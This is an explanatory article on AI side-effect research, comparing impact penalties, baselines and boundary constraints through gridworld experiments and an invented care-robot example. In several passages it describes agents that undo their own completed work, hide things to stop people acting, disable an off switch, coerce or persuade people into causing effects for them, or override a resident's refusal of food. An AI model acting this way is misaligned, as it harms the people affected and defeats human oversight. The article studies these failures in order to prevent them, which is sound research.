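# Offsetting, Interference and the Choice of Baseline: Tests for AI Safety Constraints Based on Boundaries

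## What do impact measures and boundary constraints ask of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that carries boxes or a language model that handles a company's email. Its designers' description of the goal leaves out most of the world. A robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Researchers call such damage a side effect. The side effects problem is how to build agents that avoid this damage without anyone listing every kind of it in advance.

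Agents built on language models already cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the results of 11 frontier models on a benchmark of 201 simulated office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Ambiguous instructions produced the most damage, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks with a trap in their structure.

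An impact measure penalises an agent for how far the world departs from a baseline, which is the state or course of events used for comparison. A boundary constraint forbids the agent to force its way past whatever separates a person or other living system from its surroundings. With a badly chosen baseline, an agent under an impact measure can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work or by stopping other people from changing anything. It is much less clear whether boundary constraints avoid this problem or need a baseline of their own, and the literature on them is mostly theory and forum argument.

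### The penalised reward

Most work on impact measures comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The state is how the world is at a given moment, including where a robot is standing, whether a vase is intact and who else is in the room. At each step the agent observes the state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the action, chance and other people. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

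One action needs special mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that the agent can always do nothing, and that doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The usual name for this action is "noop"; "inaction" will do as well. At each step their agent receives

r(state, action) − β · d(next state; baseline)

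Here r is the reward for the task, the deviation measure d gives how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of β with two tasks. In one, the agent would break a vase by taking the shortest path to its destination. In the other, it must break eggs to make an omelette. Both kinds of damage are irreversible, but only the broken vase is unwanted.

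A single formula can separate them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the short path is worth 1 point more than the detour, the omelette is worth 20 points, and the broken vase and the broken eggs each have a deviation of 0.5, which is penalized once. With β at 10, the penalty for either breakage is 5 points, so the agent walks around the vase and makes the omelette. With β below 2 it breaks the vase, and with β above 40 it doesn't make the omelette. The formula therefore works if the designer finds a value in between and every intended effect brings enough reward to outweigh its penalty. A flat prohibition on irreversible change would have ruled out the omelette however many points it was worth, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

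The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and each can fail in its own way. If the baseline is a room full of intact vases, and the deviation measure depends only on whether the agent can still return the room to that state, breaking one vase incurs the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this problem to the deviation measure and fix it by averaging over all the states that have become harder to reach.

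The same impact measure can give different results with different baselines. If somebody else breaks a vase, a measure that compares the room with how it was when the agent was switched on counts the damage against the agent. It does not if the comparison is with how the room would have been without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues trace both the undoing of good work and the obstruction of other people to the choice of baseline. They consider three: the world at the start, the world if the agent had never acted, and the world if it had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses from the same three.

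A formula of the same form also appears outside robotics. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses medical treatment among its examples, subtracts β times a rate of harm from the outcome, and measures the harm against a reference action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also needs a point of comparison, and uses "baseline" to mean the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below that value is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

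Oddly, the better deviation measures protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points this out for attainable utility preservation, a well-known impact measure based on how well the agent could still pursue various other goals. The reachability measure is similar, since it counts the states that the agent itself could reach. People benefit only insofar as their interests happen to align with the agent's future abilities. The boundary proposal, by contrast, includes the person in its definition.

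### What a boundary is

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Its examples are a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. An arbitrary rule or social convention does not qualify on its own, because outsiders must be able to observe the separation too. Some authors prefer the word "membrane" for this reason.

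Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world into four parts: the inside of the system, called its "viscera"; its actions, which the inside mostly controls; its perceptions, which the environment mostly controls; and the environment, which is everything else. The actions and perceptions make up the boundary. In the ideal case, the environment affects the inside only through perceptions, and the inside affects the environment only through actions. Critch calls influence that reaches the inside or the actions without passing through perception "infiltration", and gives a formula for it in terms of information.

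A cell's inside is its chemistry, its perceptions come through the receptors on its membrane, and its actions are the substances it releases. A toxin that tears the membrane open reaches the chemistry without going through the receptors. A person's inside includes thoughts as well as organs. Drugging a person's coffee can change their thoughts without going through their senses, whereas a spoken argument reaches them through their hearing.

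A house fits more loosely, with the family and their rooms inside and the family deciding who comes through the door. In Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), an electrician may change things in your home by making repairs you have agreed to, but may not sneak in to unplug your living-room heater, even if that would prevent electrical problems. Critch treats all such separations as approximate, and does not think an electrician who overhears your phone call and makes a joke has done anything terrible.

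Crossing a boundary is also different from violating it. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms (paramecia) that open up to exchange DNA. Each opens in accordance with its own way of making decisions, so their boundaries are crossed but not violated. A human equivalent is asking your boss before hugging them.

Critch first introduced boundaries for a purpose similar to that of a baseline. Theories of bargaining need a "disagreement point", the outcome each party falls back on if the talks fail. That outcome stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks, and for many people the protected place is their home. Boundaries were therefore used from the beginning to fix a reference point, which is a reason to be cautious about the idea that they make reference points unnecessary.

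Work on current agents now commonly uses the same words in a different sense. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 cases as "boundary violation", meaning that an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. This is the boundary of a task, and an agent can overstep it by sending an unwanted email without interfering with anyone's body or mind. Critch's boundaries belong to living systems, whether or not anyone has given the agent a task.

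### From too much impact to violated boundaries

Critch connects the two proposals by describing impact regularisation, another name for penalising impact, as a way for an AI to detect when its work is "too much". This will often mean that the work violates the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. Critch's examples are encroaching on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom, moving money out of a company without permission, and destroying a beautiful park to build a road. Encultured AI (2022), Critch's start-up, had similarly suggested a few months earlier that attempts to minimise side effects can often be described more specifically as attempts to respect boundaries.

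Boundaries are attractive because they specify which differences between two worlds should matter to the agent, whereas an impact measure has to weigh every difference. Critch also expects observers to agree on boundaries more readily than on preferences, because one can in principle measure the flow of information between two parts of the world.

But "often" does not mean always, and Critch offers examples rather than a proof or an experiment. An action can violate a boundary with little impact, and an impact measure can cover things that have no boundary of their own. The electrician who breaks in to unplug a heater has plainly violated a boundary, but the unplugging is a tiny, reversible change that most deviation measures would barely register. The vase is not alive, so a boundary constraint can protect it only through the household it belongs to, and someone has to decide that the household's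 boundary includes its belongings.

### Three rules for a care robot

"Respect boundaries" can mean several things, which we can compare using one example. A care robot shares a home with a resident. The robot can cook, bring medicine, tidy, answer the door, or stand still, which counts as inaction. The resident can eat a meal or refuse it, go out, or fall ill. Visitors come and go. In Critch's terms, the resident is the protected agent, whose body and thoughts are inside the boundary. The resident perceives the robot's words and the smell of dinner, and acts by speaking, eating or leaving. The robot, the kitchen and the visitors are the environment. Both the example and the verdicts on it below are invented, and no published experiment has tested these cases.

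A non-violation norm requires that the robot not itself violate the resident's boundary. Lakin (2023) reports a plan of this kind in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, would extract from a confined AI only plans that verifiably meet safety criteria, including not violating the natural boundaries of humans. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a similar idea from Bajgar and Horenovsky, that an AI should recognise when a planned action risks violating negative human rights and refrain, and that no other goal should be able to overrule this. That last condition distinguishes their idea from the penalised reward, where a large enough r always outweighs the penalty.

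The norm is narrow. In the discussion under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad said that withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't violate a boundary. Destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely doesn't either, so davidad would add a few positive goals, such as clean water and food.

A robot with a boundary-protection goal tries to reduce boundary violations by anyone. This kind of goal was also proposed by davidad for a "night watchman", a single powerful AI that guarantees its citizens a basic level of security. Its score would depend on the citizen who fares worst, counting both violated boundaries and lack of access to natural resources. The methods for protecting boundaries go far beyond self-restraint. Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) considers restricting weapons, keeping threats at a distance, predicting attacks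 and strengthening potential victims' defences.

Another rule tells the robot to keep the resident in a given condition, say healthy and fed. This is different from respecting the resident's boundaries, though most violations we worry about do leave people worse off. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) has examples that show the difference. Someone who injects harmless saline into your arm violates your boundary without changing your condition.

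| Event | Non-violation norm | Boundary-protection goal | Keep the resident in a given condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot injects saline while the resident sleeps | Forbids it | Counts against it | No objection |
| A visitor slips a sedative into the resident's tea | No duty to act | Reason to step in | Reason to step in |
| The resident refuses dinner and loses weight | No duty to act | No reason to act | Reason to press food on the resident |
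| The resident develops cancer | No duty to act | No reason to act, if the disease arises inside the boundary | Reason to treat it |

The row about dinner is the worrying one, because a robot that must maintain the resident's weight has a reason to override the resident's refusal, which a non-violation norm forbids. A requirement to maintain a condition is an impact measure applied to one person instead of the whole world, because it penalises departures from a reference condition. Anyone who moves from "do not violate" to "keep intact" has therefore adopted a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

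### The three tests

One test is whether the rule rewards the robot for undoing its task. If the robot brings medicine and the resident recovers, the recovery counts as a deviation from a baseline in which the resident stays ill. A robot that has already collected its reward can then lower its penalty by letting the illness return. Undoing one's own effects to get back to the baseline is called offsetting. Offsetting can be harmless, as when the robot opens a window to air the room and closes it afterwards, so the test concerns only effects that were the purpose of the task.

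A rule creates an interference incentive if it rewards an agent for stopping others from acting. Suppose a resident wants to eat the last slice of cake, which can't be undone. A robot penalized for every irreversible change since it was switched on does better if it hides the cake. For a boundary rule, the test is whether the robot bars the door to visitors because one of them might do harm. Krakovna and colleagues regard freedom from bad incentives like these as a bare minimum for an agent that is both safe and useful, so passing the test does not show that a rule is safe.

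Impact measures and boundary rules both require someone to specify the undisturbed case. This is explicit in an impact measure, because the designer has to fill in a baseline in the formula, but harder to spot in a boundary rule. Critch's infiltration, for instance, depends on a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, which somebody has to supply. The choice is more concrete in the care robot's home, where the undisturbed resident might be someone who cooks alone, someone whose daughter comes by every evening, or someone who eats very little. A boundary rule could handle the cake and the medicine well only because its designer had already settled which of these residents to assume.

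## How do baselines lead an agent to undo its work or stop others?

Suppose the resident starts the care robot on Monday. On Tuesday the resident eats the last slice of cake. On Wednesday the robot's medicine clears up the resident's infection, and on Thursday the robot opens a window. The baseline determines which of these changes count as the robot's impact.

A starting-state baseline compares Thursday's home with Monday's. All three changes count, including the cake, which the robot never touched. An initial inaction baseline compares Thursday's home with how it would be if the robot had stood still all week. The resident would have eaten the cake anyway, so the cake doesn't count, but the cure and the open window still do. A stepwise inaction baseline compares the home with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action, so only the open window counts.

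The penalty for the cake gives the robot a reason to interfere, and the daily penalty for the cure gives it a reason to offset. A cure can count against the robot because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, the baseline in side-effects research is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of performance.

"Stood still" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as following a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always picks the noop, the action of doing nothing. They mention an older alternative from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which nobody ever switches the AI on. The two definitions can lead to different outcomes. For example, a resident whose new robot stood motionless for three days would call the manufacturer, while a resident without a robot would not.

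*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines the baseline in another way. Its design for an agent that stays open to correction and shutdown includes an impact penalty whose reference action leaves the world exactly as it was. This is harmless in a one-round game where nothing else moves. But in a home where people walk about while the robot stands still, the same definition would penalize the robot for whatever they did in that moment, much as a starting-state baseline does.

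### How to measure the deviation

A baseline needs a deviation measure before it yields a penalty, and the experiments below compare three. Two of them use reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = γⁿ

Here n is the fewest steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is at most 1. Where chance plays a part, R is an average. When γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When γ is exactly 1, the measure is "undiscounted" and distance doesn't matter. In a world without chance, R is then 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it can't.

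Unreachability is the simpler measure. It depends only on whether, and how fast, the agent could get to the baseline state:

d(current; baseline) = 1 − R(current; baseline)

Relative reachability takes in every state of the world. For each state s it asks how much harder s is to reach from where things are now than it would be from the baseline, and then it averages over all the states, of which there are |S|:

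d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both intact, from which the agent can reach all four. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the one with only the second broken, so the penalty without discounting is 2/4. Breaking the second vase as well leaves only one reachable state and raises the penalty to 3/4. The unreachability penalty would have been 1 in both cases.

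Because of the "max", the formula counts only losses and ignores the gain when the agent's action makes some states easier to reach. Replacing the "max" with an absolute value makes gains count as deviations too.

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility, the measure used in attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of arbitrary reward functions instead of the list of states. For each function, the designer computes how much reward an agent could collect starting from the current state and from the baseline state. The penalty is the average difference between the two. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each function gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular state.

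### The sushi restaurant

Krakovna and colleagues tested each of these measures with each of the three baselines in a paper first released in 2018 and revised in 2019. They used gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time across a small board. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning, an old and simple method that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and corrects them by trial and error. It played in each gridworld 10,000 times, exploring randomly less and less over the first 9,000 games and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

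A second function, hidden from the agent, scored whether it did the job safely, with 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the bad behaviour. The experiments tested each penalty at eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the value with the best hidden score. This favours the penalties, since a real designer has no such score. It also makes the failures more convincing, because a penalty that scored 0 did so at its best setting.

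The Sushi world is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer at the end, who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the game. It can take a route that leaves the dish alone or an equally short one that knocks the dish off the belt.

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state with a dish in it, which is a large loss compared with the start of the game. Both routes take the same number of steps and earn the same 50 points, so even a tiny penalty leads the agent to save the dish. An agent with no penalty did better, scoring 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route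 and mostly left the dish alone.

All three deviation measures did nearly perfectly with either inaction baseline. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi, so the baseline already includes this outcome and the agent has no reason to prevent it.

With unreachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent also left the sushi alone, but only because it can never get back to the starting state in this world, so the penalty is always 1, its maximum, and doesn't affect the choice of route. The same problem arises in another gridworld, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it to a place from which the agent can still move it. Both pushes make the starting state unreachable, so unreachability penalizes them equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner with all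 three baselines. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path with all three.

### The vase on the belt

The initial inaction baseline passes the sushi test but fails in the Vase world, where the object on the belt is a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the game lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

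Without the agent, the vase breaks, so the world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rescuing the vase earns 50 points and each step of difference brings a penalty of 2 points. An agent that rescues the vase early and leaves it safe for the remaining 18 steps nets 50 − 36 = 14 points. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back, the world differs from the baseline for only 3 steps before the vase breaks. The agent keeps the reward and nets 50 − 6 = 44 points.

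Changing β does not help either. Let the penalty be p points a step. Leaving the vase safe nets 50 − 18p and putting it back nets 50 − 3p, so putting it back is better by 15p, an advantage that disappears only when p is zero. If p is larger than about 16.7, the agent does better by never touching the vase, and it breaks anyway. Some middle value of β could spare the vase in the agent's path and still permit the omelette, but no value here makes the agent rescue the vase and leave it safe.

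A zero penalty is possible, though, if the deviation measure gives no weight to the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues found that the behaviour under the initial inaction baseline depended on just this:

| Deviation measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts the vase back | Leaves it safe |
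| Relative reachability, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes leaves it safe | No result |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | No result |

The undiscounted versions that count only losses give the agent no reason to undo a rescue, because a rescue is reversible. An agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one, by breaking it, so it has lost nothing. With discounting, if the agent now needs four more steps to reach a state with a broken vase, the reachability of that state falls from 1 to about 0.96. The loss of 0.04 is tiny, but it recurs at every step and the agent can remove it without giving anything up. Counting gains also gives the agent a reason to undo the rescue, because an intact vase opens up states that the baseline had closed off. The mixed result for attainable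 utility probably arose because learning hadn't converged, and undiscounted attainable utility had so much trouble converging that it was left out.

All the penalties did well here with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is intact, and with the stepwise baseline. The agent with no penalty also did well, scoring 0.98.

Krakovna and colleagues list the initial inaction baseline, combined with undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, among the best combinations in the Sushi, Vase and Box worlds. But in a further experiment, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the game before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, relative reachability that counted only losses let the agent disable the switch, because staying on keeps more states within reach than the baseline does and the measure did not penalize gains. The version that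 also counted gains left the switch alone, but it puts the vase back. None of the forms of relative reachability in these experiments passed both tests with this baseline.

Another fix is to change the reward and keep the penalty as it is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest rewarding the finished state instead of the act. If every step with a safe vase earned 5 points and incurred a penalty of 2, the agent would net 3 points a step by leaving the vase where it was and would lose them by putting it back. For the care robot, this means a reward for each day the resident is well, instead of a single reward for the cure. The designer must then identify which effects belong to the task. Krakovna and colleagues consider this reasonable because the reward is meant to specify what the agent should do, and only the list of things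 it should not do is hopelessly long.

Tests of language-model agents have partly reached the same arrangement in a different way. The benchmark of office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks the goal against the final state of the mailbox, calendar and tickets, so an agent asked to reschedule a meeting fails if it later moves the meeting back. It checks side effects against a list of changes the user authorised, without measuring distance from a baseline. Every unauthorised change counts, even if the agent later reverses it. However, somebody has to write a list for every task, which is the work that impact measures were supposed to save.

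### One action at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive without such a list. In the Vase example, the agent might lose 2 points when it takes the vase off the belt, because acting and standing still then lead to different worlds. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so standing still brings no further penalty and the agent finishes with 48 points. Putting the vase back would bring a new penalty and no reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent is penalized for each transition only once, at the same time as it is rewarded for it.

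The stepwise inaction baseline also removes the incentive to interfere, as the initial inaction baseline does, because the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent skips its latest action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) names these two baselines as the main ones in use and also states that the stepwise version removes the incentive to offset. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the stepwise version partly because it guarantees no penalty for an agent that does nothing. One drawback of the stepwise version is that it also removes the agent's reason to undo effects it ought to undo.

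On its own, the stepwise inaction baseline barely works as a safety measure. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Just after the action the vase is still whole, so there is little to penalise. When the vase breaks, the agent has done nothing in the meantime, so a world in which it skipped only its latest action contains the same broken vase. The agent therefore receives almost no penalty for destroying the vase.

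The remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing from now on, one starting from the state its action has just produced and the other from the state that would exist if it had skipped the action. The penalty compares these futures instead of the two present states. The vase travels down the belt and breaks in the first future, and stays on its shelf in the second.

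Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single later moment, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with weights that shrink as the steps get further away. For unreachability, the measure becomes

d = 1 − (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · R(future with the action at step k; future without it at step k)

where k runs from 0 upwards and γ is now the discount on later rewards. In the case of the vase, take undiscounted reachability and suppose that the agent could still rescue the vase at steps 0 and 1. R is then 1 at those two steps and 0 from step 2 on. The sum comes to 1 + γ, and the penalty to 1 − (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = γ². With γ at 0.99 that is 0.98, so the agent pays almost the full price of a broken vase at the moment it puts the vase on the belt.

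All this assumes that someone can simulate the world accurately. The experiments gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible in environments much more complex than a gridworld. Their results are good evidence about which incentives a formula creates, but they don't show that anyone could compute the formula for a real home.

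### A formal test of interference

So far "interference" has meant whatever looks like meddling in a sushi restaurant. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives it a definition. Choose a baseline policy, such as always doing nothing, to represent the default course of events. Delete the reward for the task, so that the agent's only remaining incentive comes from the term that is supposed to prevent side effects. Now ask whether the baseline policy is optimal. If some other policy π earns more, so that

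W(π) > W(baseline policy)

where W is the total discounted reward from the starting state, then there is an interference incentive. The idea is that an agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task. With no task, any reason to do something is a reason to meddle.

They apply the test to a method of their own, which gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus. Their simplest example has two states with a one-way passage between them, which matches the case of the resident's cake. The cake is whole, and the resident will eat it unless the robot hides it. Suppose that half the possible future tasks need a whole cake and half need an empty plate, that the bonus has a weight of 1 and that γ is 0.99.

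After the first moment, which is the same either way, standing still earns 0.495, because only the tasks with an empty plate remain possible. Hiding the cake earns 0.985, because tasks with a whole cake remain possible and the robot can still empty the plate at any time. The bonus therefore fails the test, and standing still would earn more only if tasks with an empty plate were more than a hundred times as likely as tasks with a whole cake.

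The repair uses the baseline policy to define a hypothetical reference agent, which starts from wherever that policy would have led. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. The reference agent begins with an empty plate and can never produce a whole cake, so hiding the cake earns nothing for tasks that need one. The total for hiding falls to 0.490, below the 0.495 for standing still.

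The paper proves that this holds in any deterministic world, where every action has exactly one possible outcome. The slower of the two agents determines the credit for each task, so the real agent can never earn more than the reference agent would by itself, and it earns exactly that much by following the baseline policy. In such a world the repaired bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline, so the proof also explains why that combination left the sushi alone.

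The experiments in the Sushi world were consistent with this: the agent without the filter interfered once per game, and the agent with it never did. In the only version that could scale, where a small neural network estimated the bonus, the agent without the filter interfered 0.64 times per game and the agent with it 0.05 times.

Chance makes it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose that a visitor enters a room where the agent is standing still, and that one visitor in ten knocks over a vase. We want the agent to leave the clumsy visitor alone, and also not to break the vase itself in the other nine cases. A baseline averaged over all ten cases gives the vase a 90% chance of surviving. When the clumsy visitor walks in, the outcome is about to fall below that baseline, so the agent has an incentive to intervene. The baseline should instead be what was going to happen on this particular occasion.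 In a simulation, one can find this by running the world twice with the same random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its chance events. The 2020 paper leaves open how to do this outside a simulation, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody can repeat a real visit under exactly the same conditions.

An agent can also pass the test while allowing a terrible outcome, because the baseline policy only has to describe what happens by default. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because the agent didn't cause the outcome, and they leave the choice of baseline policy to others. Whether an agent counts as interfering therefore depends on which default its designer picked.

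### Clinginess

The customer in the sushi restaurant ignores the agent, but real people respond to what an agent does, and the inaction baselines handle those responses poorly.

An initial inaction baseline protects only what people would have done if the agent had never acted, so it can lead the agent to block their responses to its actions. For example, a robot cooks dinner, and the resident uses the free evening to invite the neighbours, who spill wine on the carpet. There would have been no party if the robot had done nothing all week, so the party and the stain are both deviations from the baseline that the robot caused. The robot can lower its penalty by talking the resident out of the invitation or by withholding the neighbours' reply.

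Turner introduced the word "clinginess" in 2018 for an agent that, in avoiding certain effects, also stops other people from causing them. The obvious fix is to penalize the agent only for its own effects. For each action in the agent's plan, Turner's version compares a simulated future in which the agent takes the action and then stops with one in which it stops just before the action. The agent is penalized for an effect only if it appears in the first future but not the second, and also happens in reality. The second condition covers cases like pushing a vase off a table and catching it, where the vase breaks in a simulation in which the agent stops after the push, but not in the real world. The agent is not penalized for what people then decide to do.

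If an agent isn't penalized for other people's effects, it can get them to do whatever it would be penalized for doing itself. A robot with a vase in its way can get the resident to remove it by persuading them that it is ugly, or by threatening to stop cooking until it is gone. Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental. Penalizing an agent for everything people do in response to it gives it a reason to restrict them, but exempting all of those responses is safe only if nobody can manipulate or coerce those people.

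The first half of the trade-off may be weaker than it looks. Keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, and a penalty that covers it could just as easily lead the agent to influence people as little as possible. Much depends on the size of the deviation, which is large if the agent locks the resident in and small if it fails to mention a phone call.

Inaction rollouts also help to some extent. If the simulated future includes the party, the robot incurs the penalty for the party when it decides to cook. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the party, and the robot has no further reason to prevent it. But before it starts cooking, the robot still has a reason to choose a dinner so elaborate that the resident has no time for guests.

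A designer would need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. A robot that forces a visitor at gunpoint to break a vase has used the visitor to break it, but a robot that moves the vase to another table, where the visitor for some reason decides to break it, has not. In both cases the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing. The difference depends on which kinds of influence on a person are acceptable, and Turner came to doubt that any concise formula could draw that line without a difficult value judgement.

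## Why does no known baseline pass every test?

A robot on its way to the shops has to open the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. It should close the door, but the stepwise inaction baseline, which did well in both the Sushi and Vase worlds, gives it no reason to.

### The open door and the red light

The problem is the timing of the penalty. When the robot opens the door, the inaction rollout compares a future with an open door and a broken vase to one with a closed door and an intact vase. The robot is therefore penalized for the vase immediately. As David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, this happens whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the vase breaking, so the robot incurs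 no further penalty for walking away. Closing the door would save the vase, but it wouldn't undo the earlier penalty, and it would delay the shopping.

The example, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, shows a trade-off. The stepwise baseline penalizes each effect only once, so the agent in the Vase world has no reason to put the vase back on the belt, but the robot also has no reason to close the door.

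The consequences are worse in traffic. Suppose an agent drives a car along a straight road and earns a reward at the far end. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps rolling at the same speed if the agent does nothing. Partway along, a traffic light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. A dead pedestrian counts as a deviation of 100 points, and we ignore the small deviation from moving the car.

When the agent pulls away, the car in the rollout goes through the red light and kills the pedestrian, whereas in the comparison future it is still parked. The agent immediately loses 100 points, although the pedestrian is unharmed. When the car reaches the light, doing nothing means driving on, so an agent that drives on matches its baseline. If it brakes, the pedestrian lives, whereas in the baseline the pedestrian dies. The agent loses only time by braking if the deviation measure counts only losses,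 but it can lose up to another 100 points if the measure also counts gains.

| Penalty in points | Drive through the red light | Stop, then drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, on pulling away | 100 | 100 |
| Stepwise inaction, at the light | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Initial inaction, at each step after the light | 100 | 0 |

Raising β doesn't help, because both plans begin with the same loss. A larger penalty can only stop the agent from setting off at all. If the trip is worth more than the penalty, the agent sets off and runs the light.

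The initial inaction baseline handles this case correctly. It compares the street with one where the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent avoids the penalty by stopping. It also gives the robot a reason to close the front door. But under this baseline, agents put the rescued vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues object that the stepwise version's inaction rollout leaves out everything the agent plans to do next. If a robot plans a jump, for example, the rollout doesn't include its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. A robot that planned to close the door would then lose very little by opening it. But once the door is open, the robot can drop that part of the plan and walk away, which again matches the baseline and saves time. The new rollout therefore works only if something holds the robot to its original plan.

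### Which effects should an agent undo?

Lindner and colleagues distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting by the role an effect plays in the task. The open door was only a means of getting to the shops, so the robot should close it. The intact vase in the Vase world and the resident's recovery after the robot brings medicine are consequences of completing the task, so an agent should not undo them.

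Agents go wrong here because of how people write rewards. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the task's consequences, because listing them all is impossible in all but simple tasks. The impact measure then counts those consequences as deviations, even though they are often why anyone wanted the task done. An open door and a healthy resident both differ from what would have happened without the robot, and the size of the difference doesn't show which one was the purpose of the task.

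For tasks with a definite goal, Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent must not interfere with anything the goal state causes, but it may undo its other effects. In the Vase world, the goal state causes the vase's survival, so the agent must not undo it. The front door is open before the robot reaches its goal, the shop, so the robot may close the door.

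This is the only proposal here that uses the distinction directly, but it needs an accurate causal graph. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend it to tasks in which the agent earns rewards bit by bit. Another problem is that it protects bad consequences of the goal along with good ones. Suppose the goal is to have a hot dinner on the table. The dish feeds the resident but also scorches the table. A rule against changing the consequences of the goal would stop the robot from putting a mat under the dish.

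### Four attempts at a repair

One repair keeps the initial inaction baseline and rewards every state in which the task remains done, such as each day the resident is well. The robot can still reduce its penalty by closing the door. The designer must set the reward higher than the penalty for leaving the task done.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other damage. If each healthy day earns the robot 5 points and loses it 2 for deviating from the baseline, it gains 3 points a day. It would turn away all visitors to keep out germs if the penalty for this were less than 3 points a day and there were no other way to keep the resident well. The designer could set the reward just above 2, but would have to know the penalty for a recovery in advance. Second, some tasks, such as keeping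 someone company, never reach a finished state. Third, a robot that keeps earning points after finishing its work has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Another fix leaves the one-off reward unchanged and restarts the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent collects a reward. In the Vase world, the agent gets its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The new baseline starts with the vase safe, so putting the vase back on the belt would be a deviation. The shopping robot earns nothing between opening the door and reaching the shop, so its baseline still has the door closed, and closing the real door reduces its penalty. The car stops at the red light for the same reason.

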